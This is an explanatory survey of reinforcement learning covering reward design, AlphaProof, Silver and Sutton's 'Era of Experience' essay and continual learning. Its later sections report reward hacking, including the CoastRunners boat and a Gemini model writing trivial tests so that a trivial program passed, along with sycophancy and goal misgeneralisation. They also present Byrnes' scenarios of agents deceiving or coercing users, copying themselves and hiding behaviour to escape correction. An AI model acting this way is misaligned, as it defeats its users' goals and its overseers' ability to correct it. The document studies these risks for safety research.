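In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma, though they admit the label is unfair because Sutton offered the idea as a hypothesis. They want to drop the other two dogmas entirely, but ask only that researchers recognise the limits of this one. They give a walk on the beach and breakfast as an example of things that are hard to measure on a single scale. They suggest that researchers stay open to other ways of describing a goal, including constraints, logical formulas and open-ended goals.

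Abel has since moved to the University of Edinburgh. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. They survey languages for expressing goals and judge that several, including constraints, strict priorities and average reward, can express more than a Markov reward can. Markov rewards remain attractive because they suit efficient algorithms that calculate long-term value one step at a time.

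*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes much further and argues for eliminating the reward function. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long games with rare rewards, such as Zelda, and holds that maximising reward makes an agent's plans impossible to interpret. These are objections to using rewards for planning, and they could be right even if every goal could be written as a reward.

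### Giving an agent a goal

A user who gives an agent a reward also decides, often without meaning to, how all the outcomes it covers compare. The owner of a kitchen robot may have no idea how many dropped forks are as bad as one scuffed wall, but the robot's reward will imply a number. If the owner would refuse some trade-off however much they gained in return, or cannot compare the outcomes at all, no choice of numbers will express that.

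The right reward may also depend on where the agent works. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the building can write a reward that penalises every room with no way back. In an unknown building the designer cannot list those rooms, and no single reward expresses the instruction in all buildings. Abel and colleagues likewise found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

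Even when a suitable reward exists, someone has to find it. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes Alice's list of acceptable policies and returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But even their test grid, which has nine squares where Bob must choose among four directions, allows 262,144 policies. For larger problems, people write rewards by hand or have a system learn them from feedback.

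A handwritten reward can easily express something other than the intended goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims to beat the previous day's time. If getting slower carries no penalty, the runner collects the most reward by slowing down and speeding up again forever. The remedy is to penalise each slower day by as much as the runner was rewarded for the improvement it undoes. A user is unlikely to think of that penalty, but can say that the marathon is the aim and the daily times are only a means to it.

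## AlphaProof and learning mathematics from a proof checker

A reward for proving theorems is much easier to write than one for tidying a kitchen, because a computer can check a proof without a person having to judge it. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically. If the proof passes, it is correct, assuming the kernel has no bugs.

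Google DeepMind used this check to train AlphaProof, an agent similar to AlphaZero. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe how it works in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Lean gave AlphaProof a perfect simulator, a clear result and unlimited practice, as in a board game. But AlphaProof also needed a large supply of problems, because mathematics has no equivalent of the empty board from which self-play produces every other position in Go.

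### A proof as a series of moves

A Lean user builds a proof with commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For AlphaProof, the state is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and an action is a tactic. The environment is Lean, which runs the tactic and returns either a new state or an error.

Take the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One proof has four steps:

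| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `intro P Q h` | Assumes that P and Q are true and names this assumption h | Q and P |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal in two | Q; P |
| `exact h.2` | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

If the agent tried `exact h.1` on the goal Q, Lean would reject it, because the first half of h is P.

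Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the agent does best by finding a short proof. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. The proof above therefore has a return of −3 instead of −4. Hubert and colleagues give a shorter one, in which Lean's simplifier does everything after the first step, for a return of −2. Counting only the longest branch rewards the agent for dividing a problem evenly. Two branches of five steps each contribute −5 to the return, while branches of nine steps and one step contribute −9, although both pairs have ten steps in total.

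Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so an agent could earn the reward without proving the theorem. AlphaProof's environment rejects tactics that use "sorry", and a separate final check confirms that the whole proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### The human material

An agent that pressed random buttons could score points in some Atari games, but random text is almost never a valid tactic. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network therefore started out like an LLM, by learning to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of public code and mathematical writing. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. In this respect AlphaProof is more like the original AlphaGo, which began by learning from expert games, than AlphaGo Zero.

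The practice problems also came from people. The team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and used a version of Gemini, Google's LLM, to translate them into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand to train the model. The model then produced many Lean versions of each collected problem, about 80 million in all.

Many translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For example, if the translator turned "every positive number" into "every number", the new statement might be false, and AlphaProof could practise finding a counterexample.

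### Search and learning

AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's uses both. The list of legal moves in Go is finite, but a tactic can be almost any text. The search therefore considers a sample of the network's suggestions and requests more at the states it visits often. It converts the estimated number of steps into a score between 0 and 1:

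Q = γ^(n − 1)

Here n is the number of steps left. If γ were 0.9, a state one step from the end would score 1 and a state ten steps away about 0.39. Where a goal has split into parts, the search instead favours the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them. AlphaZero has to choose a move and wait for its opponent, but AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps extending a single tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

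During training, a scheduling program picks a problem and randomly assigns the agent to prove or disprove it. The program favours new problems and those the agent solves only some of the time, much as XLand's system chose tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. When the agent succeeds, the network learns to predict the tactics in the finished proof and the number of steps remaining at each point, while failed attempts are discarded.

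This is close to imitation, except that the agent mostly imitates its own proofs, once the kernel has verified them. One in ten training examples still came from Mathlib.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 TPUs for 20 days, and translating the problems took about 100,000 more. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not match this even with far more search.

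### Practising on variants of a hard problem

People who get stuck on a problem often try an easier version. AlphaProof does something similar, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and further rounds of rewriting bring the total to hundreds of thousands. A copy of the agent then trains on these variants and the original problem, so its network adapts to that one problem.

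The team tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 from the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates:

| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

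The last row used a thousand times as much computing as the second, so the variants may not account for all of the improvement. Results also varied widely by subject. With variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The team stopped AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 problems came out. AlphaProof then solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither combinatorics problem. Lean's library lacked many of the concepts needed for the geometry problem, so the team used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*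 (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of it.

Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points and solved the hardest problem in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. However, it needed two to three days for each solution, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

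Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One, about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, was so awkward to translate that they had not finished after a day. Hand translation probably made little difference to the score, because in a side experiment the automatic translator successfully translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

For four of the problems, contestants had to find an answer and prove it. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof quickly disproved at least 98% of the wrong answers for two of the problems it solved, but only 7% for the hardest.

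The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the two judges, was very impressed that the program had found a "non-obvious construction". The blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* is less enthusiastic. On the number theory problem, AlphaProof found the key idea and used it much as an official solution does. On the hardest problem, which concerns an unknown function, a human solver would first establish some general facts about the function. AlphaProof instead applied the given equation repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. The proof is valid but gives a reader little idea of why the result is true.

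The blog post suggests that this style may come from rewarding only the outcome. The published reward supports this, since it favours valid, short proofs whether or not people can learn from them. Mathematicians usually want an explanation too, and Lean cannot check whether a proof provides one.

### A hundred thousand proofs and a hundred million

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience can take AI beyond human data. They write that AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more.

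The first figure is compatible with the 300,000 steps from Mathlib if each proof supplied about three steps. The second is harder to check because Hubert and colleagues report 80 million problems but do not say how many proofs AlphaProof found. It could prove the same problem several times, so a hundred million proofs is possible. Many of them would be related, though, because the problems were versions of about a million written by humans.

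The comparison also leaves out most of the human contribution, including the 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, the original problems and the experts' translations. Hubert and colleagues call the pre-training "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller set of formal proofs. Silver and Sutton also credit the Olympiad medal to AlphaProof alone, although a quarter of the points came from AlphaGeometry 2.

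They are still right that AlphaProof learned a great deal from its own attempts. Its main training started from a network that had only imitated people, and its results on unseen problems improved steadily from there. The experiment shows that an agent can go well beyond the human proofs it has studied, but not that it could do without them, since the team did not report a version that learned from scratch like AlphaGo Zero.

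### Gold without a proof checker

A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that worked entirely in ordinary language, from reading the official questions to writing its proofs, and finished within the contestants' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad for 35 points, enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked the proofs.

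So a system can write correct Olympiad proofs without checking them in Lean, and without the hand translation and days of computing that AlphaProof needed. However, the 2024 and 2025 contests were not equally hard. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares them using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Gemini solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 and missed one rated 50. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, and the 2025 contest had no problem close to that level. A formal system from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems as Gemini, so the contest did not show which approach was better.

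Language models have since solved harder Olympiad problems. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Many recent advances in mathematics have also come from general-purpose LLMs without special mathematical training, according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

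None of this shows whether a proof checker is useful in training. Luong and Lockhart say that Gemini's training included new RL techniques and theorem-proving data, but they don't say how the system scored its attempts. Gemini was also no less dependent on people than AlphaProof, since it had a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and its instructions included hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. A fair test would train the same model on the same problems with and without a checker.

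A checker also lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* found that LLMs tended to be right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of current research. Every model the mathematician asked made the same mistake about one technical point. Human graders can catch such errors in five Olympiad proofs, but they could not mark the millions of attempts in a training run like AlphaProof's. Without a formal checker, another program has to mark them, and if it accepts some bad arguments, the agent can earn reward by producing more of them.

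## The 2025 essay on learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton propose that agents should pursue goals such as good health or fluent Spanish by acting in the world and measuring what happens. These goals have no equivalent of Lean, which AlphaProof could use to check its work. Silver and Sutton expect the data from agents' experience to far exceed the human data used in today's systems. The essay is a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence* and contains no equations or new experiments.

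Silver was then Google DeepMind's vice-president of reinforcement learning, and he presented the same ideas on the company's podcast, in *Is Human Data Enough?* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Sutton had left two years earlier, when DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory he led (Snyder, 2023, *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind*). In March 2025 the computing society ACM, which had just given him and Barto the Turing Award, listed him as a professor at the University of Alberta and a research scientist at Keen Technologies. The essay therefore gives the views of one senior Google DeepMind researcher and one outsider, and is not a company plan.

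### Simulation, human data, experience

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, RL agents mastered Go, poker, StarCraft II and other tasks that had a simulator and a clear reward. In the era of human data, LLMs proved far more versatile, and most of the field switched to them. In the era of experience, which Silver and Sutton call imminent, agents would again learn mainly from their own experience, but on the wide range of tasks that LLMs can handle.

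According to the essay, the agents of the first period never moved from closed problems with a single, precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. The physical world was only part of the difficulty, since Silver and Sutton's list of successes includes a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube and a system that cut the cooling bill of Google's data centres. Those tasks had narrow goals that a designer could write as a reward, which is much harder to do for a goal like "improve my fitness".

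Human text covers a wide range of tasks, so training on it gave LLMs the breadth that RL agents lacked. Silver and Sutton think that in gaining this breadth, the field lost its systems' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. LLM developers still used RL, but mostly with people rating the model's answers. The raters took the place of a value function, human examples reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human language reduced the need for a world model. In September 2025 Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge leaves open "the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn for itself" (quoted in Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*).

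The essay also says that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but gives no figures. Whether human data limits what AI can do is still in dispute.

### Streams instead of short conversations

An LLM typically answers a question, perhaps after some reasoning or a few actions, and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. It aims only at results within the current one. Silver and Sutton want each agent to have a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years, as a person's does. A language tutor, for example, could follow a learner over years and change its teaching methods as it learned what worked.

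This requires value functions that an agent can learn before a sequence ends. AlphaZero could wait for the end of a game, but a stream may have no end. Temporal-difference learning works without an ending, but a distant reward takes many updates to affect the choices that led to it, as in the fork-and-vault example. An agent that makes one decision an hour makes 4,320 decisions in 180 days.

Temporal abstraction reduces the number of decisions an agent has to make. In 1999 Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed that agents learn options, such as "walk to the station". An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop. An agent that chose among week-long options would make about 26 decisions in those 180 days.

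### Actions beyond dialogue

Most LLMs of the human-data period responded to a user's text with text. They first learned to use software mainly from human examples, and later increasingly by running code and observing the result. By early 2025, prototypes could also operate a computer through the same screen a person uses. Silver and Sutton want agents to use such screens when they work with people and to call programs directly when they work alone. Agents could also act on the physical world through digital connections, for example by pointing a telescope or moving a robotic arm in a laboratory.

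An agent with this much freedom needs a good way to explore. DQN made random moves, which were harmless in Breakout, but random medical advice could hurt someone. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, adds that a health app can interact with each person only a limited number of times, and that people may delete it if the advice comes at a bad moment. Silver and Sutton predict "principled yet practical methods for real-world exploration" but don't describe any.

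### Rewards from consequences

When developers refine an LLM with human feedback, a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that an agent trained this way cannot find strategies that its raters undervalue. AlphaGo's move 37 supports their argument, since a reward based on the commentators' first opinion of the move would have discouraged it.

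"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which measure what an agent's actions led to. A tutoring agent's reward could come from exam results, and a materials research agent's from the strength of a sample. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty. Such a report is grounded because the person has eaten the cake, unlike an expert who judges the recipe only by reading it. AlphaProof's reward was also grounded, because Lean checked each proof.

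Consequences may take months to appear, so the agent again needs a value function to estimate them in the meantime. It also needs a way to choose among signals such as heart rate, income and exam results. The essay suggests a neural network that selects and combines these signals according to the user's goal and feedback.

### Planning with a world model

Many LLMs reason by writing a chain of thought in ordinary language. Developers have trained them to imitate human reasoning, or to reason their way to answers that experts consider correct. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to discover others, perhaps using symbols or continuous numbers.

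Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with a world model, as MuZero did in games. The Dyna algorithm, which Sutton introduced in 1990, learns a model from real experience and uses it to practise on simulated steps. An assistant's model would have to predict how a person's body and behaviour respond to advice, which is much harder than predicting a chess game.

Silver and Sutton support this with a thought experiment about an agent trained only on the human reasoning of its day. Five thousand years ago it might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move past each view. This is a good argument for testing ideas against the world, but a weaker one for abandoning human forms of thought, because the physicists who went beyond Newton still reasoned in words and equations.

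### A health assistant over six months

The essay returns several times to a health assistant that reads a user's wearable devices. Suppose a user asks it in January to improve their fitness. An ordinary chatbot might suggest a training plan and never learn whether it worked. The new assistant can observe heart rate, sleep and steps for itself, and it considers two recommendations that Silver and Sutton mention, a local gym and a health podcast. Its world model predicts that the gym will leave the user tired for three weeks before it helps, while the podcast will lead to a few extra walks. With invented rewards, the choice looks like this:

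| Recommendation | Weekly reward, weeks 1–3 | Weekly reward, weeks 4–24 | Total after 3 weeks | Total after 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | −1 | +1 | −3 | 18 |
| Podcast | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The gym's total doesn't pass the podcast's until week 8, so an agent that looked less than eight weeks ahead would recommend the podcast. The long stream and the value function therefore change the advice.

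In February the user reports exhaustion after evening sessions, and the watch records less sleep than the world model predicted. The agent corrects the model and tries morning sessions. By June the user's resting heart rate has fallen, and the agent can treat "a week of morning training" as a single option when it plans the summer.

The agent has only 24 weekly results to learn from, whereas AlphaZero learned from millions of games. It also cannot go back to January and try the podcast instead, so it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the gym and how much from longer days and better weather. Combining the experience of many users would help with both problems, but the essay does not discuss this.

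### What the essay leaves open

Silver and Sutton give many examples of possible observations and rewards, but they describe only one new mechanism in any detail, a network that adapts the reward to the user. They explain what value functions, exploration, world models and temporal abstraction are for, and predict that researchers will develop better versions of them.

Sutton has since outlined his own architecture, OaK, in an August 2025 talk. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes five steps by which an agent would build its own abstractions. A health assistant might first construct a feature, such as whether the user is well rested. It would then set itself the subtask of making this true, learn an option that does so, learn a model of what the option leads to, and use the model to plan. Every part keeps learning, and each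 weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The talk drew on many separate pieces of research and did not test a finished system.

Silver's and Sutton's later statements also differ in emphasis. The essay states that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation. Silver (2025) called the transition "inevitable" in the summary of a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*. But when Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen to found Oak Lab in July 2026, Sutton wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas", according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. If Sutton is right, the missing algorithms are a larger part of the problem than the essay suggests.

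### Progress on continual learning

An agent gains little from a stream of experience if it cannot keep what it learns. Continual learning means improving from experience over time without losing earlier abilities. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. When a neural network learns a new task, the changes to its weights can destroy what it learned from earlier ones.

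Most LLMs avoid the problem by not learning after release. In Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026), Behrouz and Mirrokni wrote that deployed models "remain largely static". A model can use new information within a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends. Behrouz, Mirrokni and their co-authors compare this to amnesia in which a person can't form new memories.

Silver and Sutton count any adaptation by trial and error as RL, so they allow two remedies. An agent may update its weights, or keep them fixed and adapt using the information in its context.

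Research on the first remedy gives some support to the essay's emphasis on an agent's own experience. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used several Llama and Qwen models to compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. RL caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. They traced the advantage to on-policy data, meaning outputs that the model itself produced during training. *RL's Razor* (2025) reached the same conclusion. On-policy data probably helps because a model's own outputs are close to what it already does, so learning from them changes the model less.

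The benefit does not depend on using RL throughout. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models that learned a series of tasks by supervised training. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on earlier tasks fell by about 13.9 points on average. Mixing in the model's own earlier output reduced the drop to 2.3 points with a 1% replay budget and to under 0.7 with 10%.

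In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions the essay describes by giving an agent a stream of situations, each of which it could attempt only once. Updating the model's weights helped more with later situations, and caused less forgetting, than keeping past experience in its context. Replaying stored experience was critical, as it was for DQN. The study tested only one adversarial task.

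Google researchers are also trying to change the network itself. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduced Hope, a network in which some parts update quickly and others slowly. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) added periodic "sleep". The model first transfers recent knowledge from its fast parts into newly activated weights in slower ones, which leaves the old weights intact. It then "dreams" by generating its own practice material, using RL to improve what it generates.

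In one test, models studied a passage and later answered questions without seeing it. The untrained model got 31.9% right, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 33.4%, and the full sleep method reached 48.9%. Without dreaming, the method scored only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from this self-generated practice. In another test, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had learned, while the version of Hope with the most sleep stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. These tests used small models and task sequences far shorter than a stream that lasts for years.

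Sutton is more confident. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. Oak Lab plans to use no stored data or replay. It aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns on 20 watts of power, but has not yet done so. Other new companies, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, are also working on continual learning, according to Fortune (2026).

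Commercial agents mostly use the second remedy, keeping their weights fixed and saving notes, records and reusable procedures. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that this saved material remained useful when the researchers gave it to a different model, so a company can keep its agents' experience when it changes models.

The largest test of this approach is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent reviews the design of an outdated processor core, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes notices for customers. The best system, Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks when given a second attempt after feedback on the area of the mistake. Across the 17 systems, the median gain from the feedback and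 second attempt was 5.3 percentage points.

These scores measure more than learning. An agent must satisfy every criterion to pass, and after one failure all later assignments in the task count as failed, so a low score may only mean that an early assignment was hard. A clearer test would compare each agent with a copy whose memory had been erased. Still, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

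### Risks and claimed safety benefits

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Agents may displace workers, and misuse becomes more dangerous when an agent can act alone for long periods. People will by default have fewer opportunities to intervene. A user can read a chatbot's advice before following it, but nobody can approve every action of an agent that runs for months. Systems that move away from human data and ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. If an agent stops reasoning in words, for example, its developers can no longer read its chain of thought.

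Silver and Sutton also claim three safety benefits. An agent that learns can adapt when its environment changes. People can correct a bad reward over time, for instance before a paperclip-making agent uses up the Earth's resources, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement.

Adaptation helps when a machine breaks or a pandemic changes what people need, two of the essay's examples. But an agent that keeps changing is no longer the one its developers tested. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied agents, recommends tracking each new version, checking that it still has its old skills, and releasing it only if it passes. These precautions turn continuous learning into a series of updates, so the agent would respond more slowly to the sudden changes that make adaptation valuable. An agent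 that learns to get around a faulty component might also learn to get around a safety limit in the same way, if both reduce its reward.

Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could notice when it causes distress and change its behaviour. The agent has a reason to do so only if distress lowers its reward, and even then it might learn to hide the cause instead of removing it.

The slowness of physical experiments is a weaker safeguard. Drug trials take time, but much AI research needs only computers. The search that produced DiscoRL improved a learning algorithm entirely in simulated environments. A laboratory can also run many physical experiments at once, and a good world model would reduce the number it needs. Silver and Sutton themselves expect agents to produce new materials, drugs and technologies "at an unprecedented pace". Physical experiments could still give people time to react,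 but Silver and Sutton do not estimate how much.

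## The proposal to adapt the reward to the user, and its critics

The health assistant needs a reward to learn from, and few users could define one. Silver and Sutton concede that an agent rewarded by one fixed signal, such as a step count, does not look like a general-purpose assistant that people can steer. As one possible solution, they propose a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. Users also report how satisfied they are, and their feedback adjusts the network.

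### Two nested maximisations

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. They give no equations, but one can write the idea as two maximisations, one inside the other:

Inner level: π*(w) = the policy π that maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ; w)]

Outer level: w* = the weights w that maximise E[F | π*(w)]

Here xₜ stands for the measurements at step t, w for the weights of the reward network, and F for the user's feedback. At the inner level, the agent uses ordinary RL to learn to maximise whatever reward the network currently gives it. The outer level compares possible rewards by how satisfied the user is with the behaviour each one produces.

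In a simple version of the fitness case, the reward is a weighted sum of three weekly measurements:

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × fall in resting heart rate + w₃ × sleep

Steps are in tens of thousands, the fall in heart rate is in beats per minute, and sleep is in hours a night. All three weights start at 1. In the first week the agent recommends running, and the user rates the week 8 out of 10. But the user's watch counts steps from the movement of the wrist. In the second week the agent finds that drumming practice adds steps faster than running does, and recommends that instead. With invented figures:

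| Plan | Steps | Fall in heart rate | Sleep | Reward in weeks 1 and 2 | User's rating | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 6 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Drumming | 9 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 3 | 11.5 |

The user hardly exercises in the second week and rates it 3. Running brings one more beat of improvement than drumming but 30,000 fewer steps, so the agent will choose it only if w₂ is more than three times w₁. Any weights that meet this condition raise the rating from 3 to 8, so the outer level moves towards them. Suppose it settles on 0.5 for steps, 3 for heart rate and 1 for sleep. Running now earns 13 and drumming 11.5, so in the third week the agent recommends running again.

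One rating a week has redirected everything the agent does in between. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a little human data may support a lot of autonomous learning. But the correction depended on the user noticing the problem. A user pleased with the high step count might have given the drumming week an 8 too.

Such mistakes are likely because people often judge a plan by how they think it will help them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that rewards tend to mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Someone who eats vegetables for their health may end up with an agent that maximises vegetables, and steps are likewise only a means to fitness.

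### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

The drumming week is a case of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward as written but defeats its purpose. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a well-known real case in 2016, involving the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for finishing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

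A different failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is right. The agent learns a goal that earns the same reward as the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. CoinRun needed more varied training levels, rather than the better reward that would have helped in CoastRunners.

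The agents Silver and Sutton propose never stop learning, so they would correct many such errors. For example, a CoinRun agent that reached the end and received no reward would update its estimates. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give RL agents safe motivations, names two exceptions in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Some actions are irreversible, such as an agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward. An agent may also avoid the situation that would correct it. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they expect it to be bad for them, and so never find out that it would be rewarding.

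Language models trained with RL also game their rewards. A common example is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they probably want to hear because human raters have rewarded it for doing so. In a more elaborate case, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not whether they covered the whole problem. The model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass. Its reward rose during training, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

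To make this easier to observe, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without that prompt, it would have had little left to learn. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary RL can teach a language model this trick, but not how often it would in normal training.

### Feedback rewards whatever wins approval

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably consist of RL agents. But he thinks their plan for steering these agents would fail, because an agent can game both the user's feedback and the measurements.

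Suppose the reward network can also give weight to messages that praise the user, and such messages raise the user's rating of the running plan from 8 to 9. The outer level will then reward praise, although it does nothing for the user's heart. A false report that the user's fitness has improved would work equally well if the user believed it. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could view the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, with the measured signals serving only to help earn it. On that reading, deceiving the user is a direct way to earn reward whenever it is easier than helping.

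Byrnes's own examples involve agents with far more power. If the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, such an agent could force the user to exercise under threat of death, drug the user to make them sleep, or attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe the examiner, or make copies of itself to earn or steal money in case the money proved useful. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force the user to give good feedback.

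He then considers the two-level version by imagining a pair of buttons, marked "good" and "bad", that adjust the weights on 100 measurements. He calls the set of possible weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every one of them would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever method for choosing among them does not help.

Byrnes supports this claim with examples, not a proof that every combination is dangerous, and he invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward that he can't break. His objection doesn't depend on such a proof, because the outer level ranks rewards only by the resulting feedback and so can't distinguish a satisfied user from a deceived or frightened one.

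### When trial and error stops working

Silver and Sutton rely on people to correct a bad reward over time, though they concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They compare this correction to how people set goals for one another and change those goals when somebody exploits them. On Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and called for an enormous amount of research.

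Byrnes accepts that correction works today. Researchers train an agent, observe it, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward or the environment before trying again. For the boat, they could reward progress around the course or remove the targets. He expects this method to remain useful and profitable for quite a while, but it would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, and an agent that expects its developers to change its reward could likewise hide its behaviour or copy itself elsewhere first. Silver and Sutton's comparison with human goal-setting is therefore limited, because an employer can rewrite a bonus scheme when the staff cannot prevent it.

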